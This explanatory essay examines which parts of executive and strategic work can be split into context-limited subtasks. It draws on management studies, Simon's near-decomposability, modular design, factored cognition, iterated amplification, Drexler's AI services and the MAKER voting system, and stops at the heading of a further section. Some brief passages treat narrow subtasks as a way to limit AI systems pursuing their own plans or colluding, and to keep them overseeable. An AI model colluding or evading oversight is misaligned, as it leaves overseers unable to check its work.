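# Which parts of executive and strategic work resist splitting into context-limited subtasks

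## What executives decide and what splitting a decision means

Executive work is deciding what an organisation will do, how it will divide its resources and how its parts will fit together. Most other work in an organisation can be divided into separate tasks. For example, one employee takes the orders and another packs the boxes, and neither needs to know much about the other's job. Splitting a job into subtasks and combining the results is called decomposition, and economists and management scholars have argued for most of a century about how much of an executive's job can be split this way.

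AI safety researchers care about which work can be split because a worker, whether a person or an AI system, is easier to check and has less opportunity to pursue its own plans when it sees only a small part of a job. *Factored Cognition*, a project of the nonprofit research lab Ought, explored whether "small and mostly context-free contributions" from agents who do not know the big picture can together solve a hard problem.

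### Watching executives at work

In 1916 the French industrialist Henri Fayol wrote that managers plan, organise, coordinate and control, and textbooks repeated this description for decades. Henry Mintzberg, in *Structured Observation as a Method to Study Managerial Work* (1970), complained that scholars had preferred this formula to observing managers at work. He spent a week with each of the chief executives of five large American organisations (a consulting firm, a hospital, a consumer goods manufacturer, a school system and a technology company) and logged every conversation and every piece of mail over 202 hours of work.

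Scheduled meetings took 59% of that time and desk work 22%. Unscheduled meetings, telephone calls and walks around the premises filled the rest. About half of all activities lasted less than nine minutes, and only one in ten lasted more than an hour. In one meeting, two people covered fifteen topics in eighteen minutes.

Mintzberg also sorted the 368 conversations by purpose:

| Purpose of the conversation | Share of conversations | Share of conversation time |
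|---|---|---|
| Information (receiving it, giving it, reviewing progress) | 36% | 40% |
| Requests, made or received | 34% | 18% |
| Ceremony, scheduling, outside boards and similar | 23% | 21% |
| Decisions (strategy and negotiation) | 7% | 21% |

Decisions were infrequent but took a long time. By these figures, a conversation about strategy or a negotiation lasted well over an hour, three times as long as the average conversation, and such conversations took up six or seven hours of each executive's week.

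That figure probably understates how much deciding managers do. Mintzberg coded each conversation by its ostensible purpose, and he warned in a footnote that many contacts he had filed under other purposes, including scheduling, also involved making strategy. In his worked example, "Mr. M.", a composite of the managers he watched, walks to the plant at 10:10 and seems to notice something as he passes the medical centre. Half an hour later he phones the controller to say that the medical department doesn't need its new wing because it isn't using the space it already has. The record lists this call under "informing", although it conveys a decision about money and buildings, or something close to one.

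Later studies have confirmed some of Mintzberg's findings and revised others. *Mintzberg was Right!*, a replication with four more top managers, supported his findings on every important dimension. In *Is there a 'New Managerial Work'?*, Tengblad (2006) compared top executives with the five Mintzberg had studied some thirty years earlier and found a much larger workload, more time with subordinates in groups, and less fragmentation. The fragmented workday Mintzberg described may therefore be partly a product of its period.

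Michael Porter and Nitin Nohria of Harvard Business School compiled the largest record of how chief executives spend their time. They followed 27 chief executives, whose companies had average annual revenue of $13.1 billion. For three months, assistants logged the executives' time in 15-minute blocks (Fortune, 2018). The executives worked an average of 62.5 hours a week and spent 61% of their time face to face with other people. *12-Year Study of CEO Schedules Reveals Executives Need to Improve Their Time* (Moore, 2018) reports that they attended 37 meetings a week, which took up 72% of their working time. They spent 43% of their time on their own agendas, 36% reacting to events and 11% on routine duties. BloombergQuint reported that 55% of the meeting time went to senior colleagues and 3% to customers.

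Porter and Nohria's participants are not typical managers. They came from a workshop the two ran for new chief executives, as Nohria explained in IESE's *Time check* (2019). The method also has a weakness that Mintzberg had pointed out in earlier diary studies. This kind of log is good at showing where an executive was and with whom, but much poorer at showing what they decided.

Kotter (2010), in *General Managers*, the e-book edition of a study he ran between 1976 and 1981, looked more at what managers bring to their work than at their hours. He followed fifteen general managers in nine corporations, spending almost a month with each over the course of a year. Only one headed his whole company, and most ran divisions. Kotter found that each had built up knowledge, interests and relationships that fitted one particular business, and this fit seemed central to their doing well, although many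 of them thought they could manage nearly anything. He had picked people who showed some evidence of good performance, and all fifteen were specialised, so the sample has no unspecialised manager to compare them with. The study is decent evidence that successful managers have a great deal of local knowledge, but weaker evidence that they need it.

### Routine work and the choices that remain

Much of what these executives did looks easy to hand over, such as reviewing figures, passing on news, presenting plaques and approving requests. Mr. M. signed an application for federal research money without reading it, because it needed his signature before it went to Washington, and he did not need a view of the whole company to sign it.

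Other choices are of a different sort. In *Managerial Work*, a companion paper, Mintzberg grouped the manager's activities into ten roles, some interpersonal, some concerned with information and some with decisions, and the allocation of resources belongs with the decisions. For the question of splitting, it helps to pick out three sorts of choice:

- Direction: which business to be in, which customers to serve, what to stop doing.
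- Allocation: which department gets the money, the people and the executive's own attention.
- Fit: whether choices made in different parts of the organisation work together, as when a sales team promises delivery dates that the factory has to meet.

These choices are hard to separate from routine work in an actual working day. Mintzberg twice saw a meeting with another purpose become a strategy session because of fresh news. He also planned to label each activity by business function but found that he couldn't. A meeting to settle a quarrel between two manufacturing executives might count as manufacturing or personnel, and a monthly report with sales and production figures might count as marketing, manufacturing or control. Anyone who wants to send each piece of an executive's work to the right specialist will have the same difficulty.

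### A bakery with two decisions

Suppose a bakery owner must decide this month whether to accept a contract to supply bread to a supermarket and whether to lease a second oven. The change in weekly profit depends on both decisions.

| | Decline the contract | Accept the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Keep one oven | $0 | −$200 |
| Lease a second oven | −$300 | +$400 |

With one oven, the contract means overtime and penalties for late delivery. A second oven without the contract stands idle. Together they pay.

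The owner is busy and splits the problem between two assistants. One considers the oven, given the bakery's present sales, and the other considers the contract, given its present capacity. Each has a context-limited subtask, meaning a piece of work for a person or AI system that sees only a small part of the whole situation. Both assistants answer no, which is right given what each saw, but the bakery forgoes $400 a week.

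The two choices interact, so the best option for one depends on what the owner chooses for the other. With only two choices, this is easy to handle, since the owner can put both into a single question. It gets harder as the choices multiply. Ten yes-or-no choices have 1,024 combinations, and if all ten interact, no one can safely settle any of them separately. Someone must also notice, before handing out the work, that the oven and the contract belong together, and neither assistant was in a position to do so.

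Now suppose the owner does put the two choices together and sends the table to an accountant, who recommends taking both. The owner knows that the head baker plans to leave in the spring and that nobody else can run a night shift, but didn't think to include this in the summary. It is part of the context, which is everything a decision maker knows about the situation when deciding, beyond the question itself. Handoff loss is the resulting drop in the quality of the accountant's work, compared with what the accountant would have produced with the full context. Handoff loss and the splitting of interacting choices can occur separately. A perfect summary of the oven question would still have left out the contract, and here the accountant considered both choices without knowing that the baker planned to leave.

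### When splitting loses little

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who taught administration, gave the classic account of when a complex system can be divided cleanly into parts in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). The paper begins with a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who make watches of about 1,000 parts and whose customers keep interrupting them by telephone. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and it falls to pieces whenever he puts it down unfinished, so he loses his shop. Hora builds groups of ten parts that hold together, then joins ten groups into a larger group, and ten of those into a watch, so an interruption undoes only the group he is working on.

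Simon assumed a 1% chance of interruption each time a part is added. At that rate, Tempus completes a whole watch in about 44 attempts out of a million, while Hora finishes nine in ten of his groups. Simon concluded that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. According to a set of MIT teaching notes, the computer scientist Nancy Lynch spotted an error in the calculation that put the answer off by a factor of two. The average number of part-additions needed for an unbroken run of *n* parts, with interruption probability *p*, is ((1 − *p*)^(−*n*) − 1)/*p*. Tempus therefore needs roughly 2.3 million additions for his run of 1,000 and Hora needs 1,170 for his 111 runs of ten, a ratio of about 2,000, so Simon's point still holds.

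Hora had the advantage because his watch was designed in groups of ten that were stable by themselves. If Tempus had worked ten parts at a time without changing his design, his watches would still have fallen apart. The same paper gives a second example that is closer to decision-making. A safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each, and a thief who tries combinations blindly needs fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average drops to five hundred, because the thief can judge each dial without knowing anything about the other nine. In the bakery, nothing equivalent to the click showed whether the answer about the oven, taken alone, was right.

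Simon calls a system "nearly decomposable" when its parts affect each other much less than the elements within each part do. His example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms leak a little heat, and the partitions between cubicles within a room leak a lot. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, a few hours later the cubicles within each room have almost the same temperature, though the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is at one temperature.

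In mathematical terms, let *r*ᵢⱼ be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle *i* to cubicle *j* per degree of difference between them, and set out all these rates in a square table with the cubicles grouped by room. The large numbers then fall inside blocks along the diagonal, one block per room. Every number outside the blocks is no larger than some small quantity ε. When ε is small enough, two things follow:

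1. In the short run, each part behaves almost independently of the others.
2. In the long run, each part depends on the others only in an aggregate way. Once a room has settled, one thermometer describes it, and the separate readings from its cubicles add nothing.

These two results are why near-decomposability is the condition under which splitting loses little. The first keeps interaction across the boundaries weak, so answers worked out separately come close to those someone would reach by considering everything together. The second keeps handoff loss low, because a short summary of each part contains nearly all that the other parts need from it. If either fails, the combined result can be poor even when everyone does their own piece well.

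Simon remarks that nearly decomposable systems are "vanishingly few" among all conceivable systems, but argues that they are common in nature and society. He says that in organisations, employees mostly deal with a small number of superiors, subordinates and associates, so departmental boundaries work much like the walls between the rooms. This is plausible for the daily running of a firm, but it is weaker support for splitting executive decisions, because who talks to whom does not show whose choices depend on whose. For example, the sales and production departments may rarely talk and still ruin each other's plans.

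Simon also allows an exception in his discussion of the economy. Consumption has strong links to most other sectors, so the economy does not divide neatly into blocks. A head office that sets every department's budget may be more like consumption than like one of the rooms. Choices about allocation and fit, in particular, concern the links between departments, which near-decomposability assumes are weak.

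How weak those links are in practice, and what an organisation should do where they are strong, is the main point of dispute. The dispute is over the residue, the executive work that remains once an organisation has split off everything it can at an acceptable loss. There are four main positions:

- Organisations can split almost all executive work, perhaps among many narrow AI services, and the residue is small and shrinking.
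- Some decisions are integrative judgments, which weigh many interacting considerations at once and which no one can read off from separate answers about each, so that one mind must hold the whole picture, as the telephone executive Chester Barnard held in the 1930s.
- No decision is beyond splitting, but every split costs something in quality, time or coordination, and the residue is whatever costs more to split than the split is worth.
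- An organisation can hand out all of the analysis and still needs someone to answer for the result, so what it cannot split off is responsibility.

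## The case that almost all executive work can be split

People who think organisations can split almost all executive work can accept that departments affect each other. They can argue that someone sets rules once, in advance, for how the parts interact, and that each part then needs to know only those rules and its own job. Engineers developed this idea for machines and software.

### Design rules and the IBM System/360

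In 1972 the software engineer David Parnas proposed dividing a large program among several programmers by giving each of them a design decision that might change later, such as how the program stores its data. The more obvious division gives each programmer one step of the processing. In Parnas's scheme, each programmer hides their decision from the others, who see only the interface, meaning the requests they can make of that part and what they get back.

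Organisations can have interfaces too. If a factory guarantees delivery within ten days on any order under 500 units, the sales team can promise dates without knowing about shifts, machines or suppliers. In *Modularity in Technology, Organization, and Society*, Langlois (1999) called modularity "a very general set of principles for managing complexity" and extended it from technology to organisations.

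Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark of Harvard Business School made the fullest economic case for splitting work in their book *Design Rules* (2000). Design rules are the shared decisions that the maker of every part must obey. Their main example is the System/360, a family of computers IBM announced in 1964. Before then, engineers had to design each new computer from scratch, according to the Harvard Gazette's *The impact of modularity on the computer industry* (2000). IBM was selling six lines of transistorised computers with incompatible software. After two months of work in 1961, an IBM task force proposed replacing every existing product with one unified line, according to the Computer History Museum's *Re-Imagining the Computer*.

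*Architecture of the IBM System/360* (Amdahl, Blaauw and Brooks, 1964) explains the designers' rules. The system had six models, and the fastest had about fifty times the performance of the slowest. A valid program that ran on one model had to run on any other that had enough storage and the right devices. The rules fixed how the machine looked to a programmer and left the circuits to each model's engineers. A standard connection joined the processors to printers, tape drives and other devices.

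Writing these rules meant settling conflicts between the models. Large machines more often needed long numbers, for precision, while small machines needed short ones, for speed. Amdahl and colleagues had no good data on how much precision customers used, and they decided to offer both 32-bit and 64-bit numbers on every model that did floating-point arithmetic. This settled the conflict once, in the rules, so the engineers of a small model never had to reopen it.

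Looking back on the book in 2023, Baldwin described how other firms then began selling, without IBM's permission, devices that plugged into IBM's connection points. Twelve new subindustries appeared between 1965 and 1975. By 1980 more than 200 firms had entered the computer industry, and 80% of them made modules rather than whole systems. This is good evidence that outsiders can do valuable work when they know little more than the interface.

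Baldwin and Clark also tried to calculate what splitting is worth. Suppose a product has two parts, and a redesign of either is equally likely to gain or lose $1 million compared with the old version. If the parts are inseparable, the firm must adopt both redesigns or neither. It gains $2 million one time in four and nothing otherwise, an average of $500,000. If the parts are separate, the firm keeps whichever redesigns worked and gains an average of $500,000 on each, for a total of $1 million. When outcomes follow a normal distribution, the advantage grows with the square root of the number of parts, and trying several designs for each part increases it further. In a thought experiment based on the System/360, they estimated that the modular system was worth at least 25 times as much as a comparable one-piece system.

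That number should not carry much weight. The formula requires an estimate of how widely the outcomes would vary, and Baldwin concedes that nobody found a way to make one. The two-part example also assumes that gains on separate parts add up, but they didn't in the bakery.

The book also simplifies the history. Russell (2012), in *Modularity*, called the System/360 story an "origin myth" because American military projects were using modular electronics years earlier. That doesn't affect whether the rules worked. How much workers knew about each other's work during the project matters more. Fred Brooks, who managed the software, first wanted every worker to know about everyone else's work. In Russell's retelling of Baldwin and Clark, he soon found this impractical and distracting, so workers saw only the interfaces and managers higher up did the integrating. But Brooks did not concede in print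 until 1995 that Parnas had been right about hiding information. The System/360 is therefore better evidence for hiding information between hardware makers than among programmers on one project.

It is also unclear how closely organisations follow the pattern. Baldwin reports that in about two-thirds of 142 cases, the boundaries between organisations or teams matched those between technical modules. The exceptions included buyers and suppliers who designed a part together, shared what they knew and lost nothing by it.

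### A tree of small questions

Factored cognition applies the same idea to thinking. Ought introduces it with a thought experiment in which you have fifteen minutes to answer a question and can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself, each of whom also has fifteen minutes. If each copy has 100 assistants too, the group does about 2,500 hours of thinking, more than a year of full-time work, although nobody works for longer than fifteen minutes. Ought later tested the idea with real people.

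A tree like this is far too expensive to run for every question. Iterated amplification, a method from Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, trains a model to produce the tree's answer directly. It works like this:

1. A person takes a question and asks the current model a useful subquestion, then another, up to a fixed number. The person then combines the answers into a final one.
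2. A second model learns to imitate the person's part, which is choosing subquestions and combining answers.
3. The second model takes over the person's role on many new questions, calling on the first model for the subanswers.
4. The first model learns to give the resulting final answers directly.

All four run at the same time and keep repeating. At first the model answers at random, so the person does all the work. Once the model has learned the easy answers, the person can use them to answer slightly harder questions, and the model learns those answers next. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines the simplest version as repeatedly training a model *M* to imitate Amp(*M*), which is a human answering a question with access to *M*.

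The person at the top may not need to see the whole context. Christiano and colleagues give the example of asking what the largest risks are in a hundred-page design document. Answering well requires understanding the whole document, but a person may be able to split the question without reading it all, and keep splitting the pieces until each depends on a few isolated facts.

In their most detailed example, they break down a choice between two designs for a public transit system into usefulness, cost and risks, and then into smaller questions. An executive question can be broken down the same way. Suppose the bakery owner asks, "Should we start selling frozen dough to hotels?"

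| First level | Second level |
|---|---|
| How much would we sell? | How many hotels can our van reach? How many would switch to us? What does each spend? |
| What would it cost? | What would ingredients and labour cost? What would a freezer and deliveries cost? |
| How would the present suppliers respond? | Who are they? Did they cut prices when the last newcomer arrived? |
| What else could we do with the money? | Which other projects are waiting? What would each of them earn? |

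The helper who counts hotels needs a map and a phone, not the bakery's accounts. Suppose the van can reach 60 hotels, a fifth of them would switch, and each would spend $300 a week, so sales would be $3,600 a week. Costs would be $3,000, leaving $600. The present suppliers cut prices by 10% last time, and matching that would take away $360, leaving $240. The same money could instead pay for the second oven and the supermarket contract, which together would earn $400 a week. If the bakery can afford only one of these plans, the owner can make the strategic decision to stay out of frozen dough by reading these four short answers.

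The last branch decides the answer and is the hardest to keep small. To find the $400, a helper had to consider the oven and the contract together. A helper who valued them separately would have missed it, and the bakery would have gone into the frozen dough business. The transit example has a similar branch, about what the money would earn in other uses.

A defender of splitting can reasonably reply that another subquestion could cover which of the waiting projects depend on each other. Ten projects make 45 pairs, and a separate helper could check each one. This works as long as the projects interact mostly in pairs, but if they interact in larger groups, the number of combinations to check rises back towards 1,024.

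Christiano and colleagues also point out that they need less from the tree than a company would. For training, the subanswers only have to help a little, since the model can still learn from a team of ten copies that does 10% better than one copy. The copies can also work one after another, and they have no office politics.

The experiments used five small computational tasks, such as finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points. The trained model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of example decompositions, while the ordinary method needed tens of millions of examples. However, a hand-written program did all the splitting, and the paper states that the experiments don't show whether people can break down interesting real-world tasks.

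The paper also concedes, more importantly for executive work, that solving the pieces independently "can be much less efficient than considering the problem holistically". The trained model doesn't keep the tree of subtasks and may learn to treat the problem as a whole. Iterated amplification therefore requires only that people can split a decision well enough to train a model, which is a weaker claim than that an organisation can make its decisions in pieces.

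### Services that offer plans to executives

The engineer Eric Drexler applied a similar idea to the whole economy. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposed picturing very capable AI as a large collection of services rather than a single mind pursuing its own goals. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that does a particular task within fixed limits on time and resources. In an earlier talk, EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), Drexler predicted that such systems would eventually automate practically all human tasks, piece by piece. Services could also help to build new services, because research and development is a set of fairly narrow technical tasks.

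In Drexler's report, senior human decision makers stay in charge and can call on services with some ability to plan strategically. The services propose plans, and people choose among them. A long project could then run on one service that spends an hour producing a plan and another that carries out the next step.

It is less clear how broad a request a planning service should accept. Drexler doubted that developers would treat all of biomedical research as a single task, which suggests that people would first break a goal like curing cancer into narrower ones. Readers of his report have disagreed about whether a planner that accepted the whole goal would still count as a bounded service.

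The definition limits a service's time and resources, but not its context. Under it, a planning service could read every file a company holds and return a plan within the hour. So Drexler's proposal supports the view that a company doesn't need a permanent AI executive with goals of its own, but gives much less support to the view that a planner can work from a small part of the company's information.

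The proposal came before large language models were in wide use, and many readers had imagined a separately trained system for each task. *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years* restates the idea for these models and treats general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. One model can now play many roles, and work can be split by giving each copy different instructions.

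### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves. Language models that other researchers tested on the puzzle earlier in 2025 went wrong after a few hundred moves at most.

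MAKER gives each move to a fresh copy of a small language model. The copy receives the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, but no earlier moves. It returns the next move and the new position, which go to the next copy.

Because each step is so small, the system can ask for it several times, until one answer leads every other by *k* votes. With *k* = 3, the system accepts a move if the first three answers match. Otherwise, it keeps asking until one answer leads by three. It also throws out any answer that is too long or in the wrong format, since the researchers had found that these often came from confused reasoning.

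Let *p* be the chance that a single answer is right, and assume the worst case, in which all wrong answers agree with each other. If *p* is above one half and errors are independent, the chance that the right answer wins the vote is

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

and the chance of getting all *s* steps right is this number raised to the power *s*. If single answers are wrong 1% of the time, a system without voting will usually fail within the first few hundred steps. With *k* = 3 it has about a 34% chance of finishing the whole puzzle without an error, and with *k* = 4 about 99%. The margin needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Giving each copy several moves at a time would be much worse, because whole sequences of moves would have to match and the cost would rise exponentially with their length.

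Meyerson and colleagues suggest that such systems could "efficiently solve problems at the level of organizations and societies". They also expect safety benefits, partly because copies with such narrow jobs have less chance to collude.

But the puzzle suited the method unusually well. The researchers put a known procedure for solving it in every prompt. The positions of the 20 disks contain everything the next copy needs, so no information is lost in the handoff. Each step has one correct move, so the system could count votes by exact match. The researchers distinguish carrying out a plan from having the insight to make one, and say they tested only the former.

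Voting removes errors that vary between copies, but not an error that every copy makes because they all lack the same fact. If the bakery owner had asked a thousand assistants about the oven and shown them only present sales, all of them would have voted no.

### Finding the boundaries before the answer

In each of these cases, someone had to decide how to divide the work. The IBM task force chose the boundaries between modules, a programmer wrote the decompositions for the amplification experiments, and Meyerson and colleagues took the definition of a step as given. To extend the position to strategy, its defenders must show that people or AI systems can find good interfaces before they know the answer.

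Baldwin gives a reason to doubt this. To find out which tasks depend on which, a researcher usually has to interview the people who do them, and those people may not be aware of everything they know. Nobody can trace the dependencies in a system that has no detailed design or working prototype. Most companies don't try to trace dependencies at all, and wait for the hidden ones to show up as errors and bottlenecks. IBM was better placed than most because it had been building computers for about a decade when it wrote the System/360 rules.

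Defenders can answer that finding where to divide work is itself work that can be split. Christiano and colleagues expect that a sufficiently advanced model could take over finding useful subquestions. Meyerson and colleagues have tried a version of MAKER in which some copies propose ways to divide a problem and others vote on the proposals, with promising results on multiplying long numbers. But people have known how to break up long multiplication for centuries and can check the result with a calculator, whereas a company that splits a market-entry decision badly may not find out for years.

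The position is therefore most convincing for strategic decisions that a company makes repeatedly. A supermarket chain choosing the site of its four-hundredth store can learn from 399 earlier openings which questions matter and which ones different people can answer separately, whereas a company entering its first foreign market has to guess.

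## The case that some judgments need the whole picture in one mind

Fred Brooks managed the System/360's software. Drawing on that project, he argued in *Aristocracy, Democracy, and System Design*, a chapter of *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), that conceptual integrity matters most in a large system, meaning that every part reflects the same set of design ideas. He preferred to leave out a good feature than to include one that didn't fit the rest, because users must learn the ideas behind a system before it saves them time. He concluded that a design has to come "from one mind, or from a very small number of agreeing resonant minds".

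Brooks's main evidence is his own mistake. The operating system needed specifications, a complete description of what its users would see. The manager of architecture had ten people and wanted ten months to write them, three more than the schedule allowed. Another manager had 150 people who would otherwise sit idle, and he promised to finish on time. Brooks gave the job to the 150. They finished three months late, so the larger team saved no time, and their specifications were much worse. Brooks estimated that the lack of conceptual integrity added a year to debugging.

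The extra year is Brooks's own estimate, and nobody reran the project with the ten architects to test it. But he still held his view in 1995, when he wrote that he was "more convinced than ever", according to the software website Softpanorama. By then he had taught a software engineering laboratory more than 20 times, and he insisted that even student teams of four choose an architect as well as a manager.

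Brooks thought a great deal of the work could still be split. He distinguished a system's architecture, which is everything the user needs to know, from its implementation, which is how the system does it. The architecture of a clock is its face, hands and winding knob, and a child who has learned it can read a wristwatch or a church tower clock. Once a few people had settled the architecture, Brooks thought hundreds of others could divide up the implementation, which he considered just as creative. He credited this arrangement with the success of the System/360's hardware. He and the defenders of design rules therefore agree that work can be divided once the rules exist, but Brooks adds that the rules must come from a few people.

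Fred Brooks's example of conceptual integrity is the cathedral at Reims, where eight generations of builders kept to a plan that probably came from one man, Jean d'Orbais. The later builders worked from the plan without him. If strategy is like this, an organisation needs the whole picture in one mind only while someone draws up the plan.

### Barnard's feeling of proportions

Chester Barnard thought an executive always needs a sense of the whole. He was president of the New Jersey Bell telephone company when he published *The Functions of the Executive* (1938). Iino's *Chester Barnard and His Images of Organization* notes that Barnard defined a system as something that must be treated as a whole because each part has a significant relation to every other part. He regarded organisations as systems of this kind. Simon's example of a building with weak links between rooms allows the parts to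 be treated much more separately.

Barnard doubted that analysis could do the executive's job because he saw no common measure for the things an organisation deals in, which include money and materials but also working conditions, status, reputation and personal loyalty. He concluded that finding the factors that matter most is "a matter of sense, of feeling of proportions" (quoted in Mano, 1980, *Barnard's Theory of Education for Executives*).

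The frozen dough question shows what he meant. Every helper reported a sum of money, so the owner could add and subtract the answers. Suppose instead that one helper had reported a gain of $240 a week, another that the head baker would hate the new hours, and a third that hotel customers would improve the bakery's reputation. The owner could price the baker's goodwill at, say, $150 a week and still add up the answers. But the right price depends on what else the owner has asked of the baker this year and on whether a rival is hiring, so whoever sets it needs to know a good deal about the rest of the business.

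Barnard saw a similar difficulty in the conflicting standards that people try to meet at work. A district sales manager has to satisfy the standards of the sales department, the staff and a private conscience. The head of a division has to reconcile these with the standards of production, finance, personnel and the law. One remedy is to split responsibilities more narrowly so that each person faces fewer conflicts. This helps people lower down but leaves the conflicts to whoever is above them. Mano gives the example of a production method that cuts costs but includes a dangerous step. A cost specialist would accept it and a safety specialist would reject it, but an executive who considers both might look for a machine to do the dangerous step.

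Barnard valued analysis. He thought accounting was the most important subject for business students and expected executives to need more formal reasoning in future. But he also thought that the executive's feeling for the whole "surpasses the possibilities of exposition" and comes mainly from long and close experience, so schools could not teach it as they could teach analysis.

Barnard's account of how organisations set their purposes fits less well with the idea of one mind that sees everything. He called setting purposes "a widely distributed function, only the more general part of which is executive". Each level analyses what it knows and reports upwards, the top sets general purposes, and each level below turns them into more detailed ones. Barnard complained that executives often lose touch with conditions at the bottom. Employees know little beyond their own jobs, and in Mano's reading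 they coordinate by following precedent and company custom, which function much like design rules. The executive's feeling for the whole therefore rests largely on other people's summaries.

### Judgment that nobody can buy

The economist Frank Knight gave a different reason in 1921 for why some decisions stay with one person. He was interested in uncertainty whose odds no one can calculate, unlike the odds of a fire, which an insurer can estimate. Foss and Klein (2011), in *Entrepreneurship and the Economic Theory of the Firm*, build on Knight and describe entrepreneurship as judgment about essentially new uses of resources under this kind of uncertainty. They point out that the textbook theory of the firm leaves an entrepreneur nothing to do, because all the options are known and choosing among them is a calculus problem. Real decision makers know only some of the options. A tree of subquestions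 is a poor fit for this situation, because no one can ask a helper to evaluate an option that nobody has thought of.

Foss and Klein read Knight as saying that such judgment is too costly to trade. Suppose an adviser tells the bakery owner that the town will want Korean pastries in three years. There are no past sales to check, so the owner can tell whether the advice is worth buying only by forming a view about Korean pastries. The owner could instead give the adviser a share of any profit or loss, but that would make the adviser a part-owner.

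Ronald Coase, who founded the modern economic theory of the firm, objected in 1937 that an entrepreneur can sell services to another for a fixed sum. Foss and Klein think he missed Knight's point. Yet companies do hire chief executives, and *Original and Derived Judgment* (Foss, Foss and Klein, 2006) allows for this. In its theory, only owners have original judgment, but they can delegate a wide range of decisions to employees, who then exercise derived judgment as "proxy-entrepreneurs". For example, the bakery owner might let the manager of a second shop choose the products, set the prices and hire the staff. The manager might find a new line of business or waste the flour, and the theory is largely about how to encourage the first and discourage the second. *Internal organization* (Foss and Klein, 2012) adds that employees often play a key role in finding and developing new opportunities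 for existing firms.

This weakens Knight's argument as support for keeping the whole picture in one mind. An owner who has chosen a good manager and delegated nearly everything still exercises original judgment, but may know very little about bread. The theory shows why someone has to place the bet, but not that this person needs to know everything relevant to it.

Rapp and Olbrich (2022), in *From Knightian uncertainty to real-structuredness*, divide judgment into four kinds: judgments about the effects of an action, how to appraise the alternatives, the goals behind the action, and how to resolve the decision. Four people could not simply take one each, because the appraisal depends on the effects and the goals. But the list does count against treating judgment as a single act that can't be analyzed.

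### A report handed in beforehand

AI researchers have made similar objections to splitting up thought. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), a reply to Drexler's proposal, Richard Ngo used writing the reply as an example. Ngo had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which came from conversations and essays, drew on wide background knowledge, and kept changing during the writing. Ngo could not see how one service would understand the ideas and another would write the essay.

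Ngo objected to requiring that people specify a system's parts and the connections between them, or even understand them, because Ngo expected such systems to compete poorly with those that learn their own structure. The objection doesn't rule out AI systems with separate parts, since a system might learn its own way of dividing the work. Ngo thought it probably applies to iterated amplification too, but less strongly, because that method allows many layers of splitting that no human can follow. However, a division of work that nobody understands is much harder to oversee, which is a problem for safety researchers.

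Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, explained the difficulty through his view of understanding as many small routines that run in parallel, each mostly idle until its own cue appears. A programmer can rely on the rough rule that Python code runs the same on Windows and Mac because exceptions, such as a file path or a call to a system library, trigger other routines.

Byrnes compared this to a team meeting. You sit quietly until a colleague suggests something you tried last week, and then you speak up because you know it didn't work. In factored cognition, he said, you would present your report at the start and leave the room, without mentioning the failure because nobody had yet suggested the idea that made it relevant. John Wentworth is also sceptical of factored cognition, but he argues from the trouble human groups have in dividing problems, while Byrnes argues from what happens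 in one person's mind. Byrnes called himself only "cautiously pessimistic", and agreed with a reader that the problem might have a solution.

### Three different claims

These writers are often taken to be making one argument, but they rely on three claims that can be true or false separately.

| Claim | Who relies on it | What would get round it |
|---|---|---|
| The parts interact | Brooks, Barnard | Putting the choices that interact into one question |
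| Nobody can tell in advance which facts will matter | Byrnes, Foss and Klein, and Ngo in part | Keeping the people who know things available until the decision is made |
| The knowledge cannot be put into words | Barnard | Giving the decision to whoever has the knowledge |

If the only difficulty is that choices interact, a good summary of the right choices is enough for an AI system. If the difficulty is telling which facts are relevant, a system that reads every company file with the question in mind might do well where one that reads a summary would fail. If the knowledge was never put into words, reading all the files won't supply it either.

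Eric Van den Steen, an economist, has since built a formal theory of strategy on the first claim. The obvious objection to that claim is that firms delegate large decisions all the time. A division head may decide which factory to close and which product to drop without consulting the other divisions. If everything affected everything else, such decisions would go badly far more often than they seem to.

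That reply proves less than it appears to, because companies tend to draw division boundaries so that the strongest interactions fall inside them. The head of a division, like most of Kotter's general managers, then has a whole picture of something smaller. This kind of delegation shows that a company can divide itself into smaller wholes, but not that anyone can divide the division head's own decision among helpers who each see one piece of it.

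The second claim is weaker if helpers can stay involved. A company can send each draft of a plan to everyone who might know something relevant and ask whether anything in it worries them. With 20 specialists and five drafts, that takes 100 readings, which is tedious but possible. But it works only if the draft contains the cue. Someone who knew that the head baker was leaving would object to a plan that mentioned a night shift, but might see nothing wrong with one that said only "increase output". Decision makers can also resolve different sources of uncertainty one at a time. *Entrepreneurial Judgment, Uncertainty, and Resource Mobilization* describes two ways for entrepreneurs and investors to do this, so they don't have to agree on the whole project at once. One person working alone also misses cues, particularly on fragmented days like those Mintzberg recorded.

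The third claim is the hardest to test. An executive who decides well and cannot explain why may have a real sense of the whole, or may have been lucky and put together a story afterwards. The organisation theorist Karl Weick argued that people make sense of much of what they do at work this way, by developing plausible accounts in retrospect. Barnard was describing work he had done himself, and neither he nor his readers could easily tell whether he had a real sense of the whole or had been lucky. A fair test would be to give the same files to experienced executives and to capable newcomers and compare their decisions.

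The case of Mintzberg's Mr. M. fits Byrnes's claim about cues better than Barnard's claim about knowledge beyond words. Mr. M.'s call about the medical wing seems to show the feeling for the whole that Barnard had in mind, but the fact behind it was easy to put into words, and the controller had lacked a reason to go and look at the medical department.

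## The case that splitting has a price, not a limit

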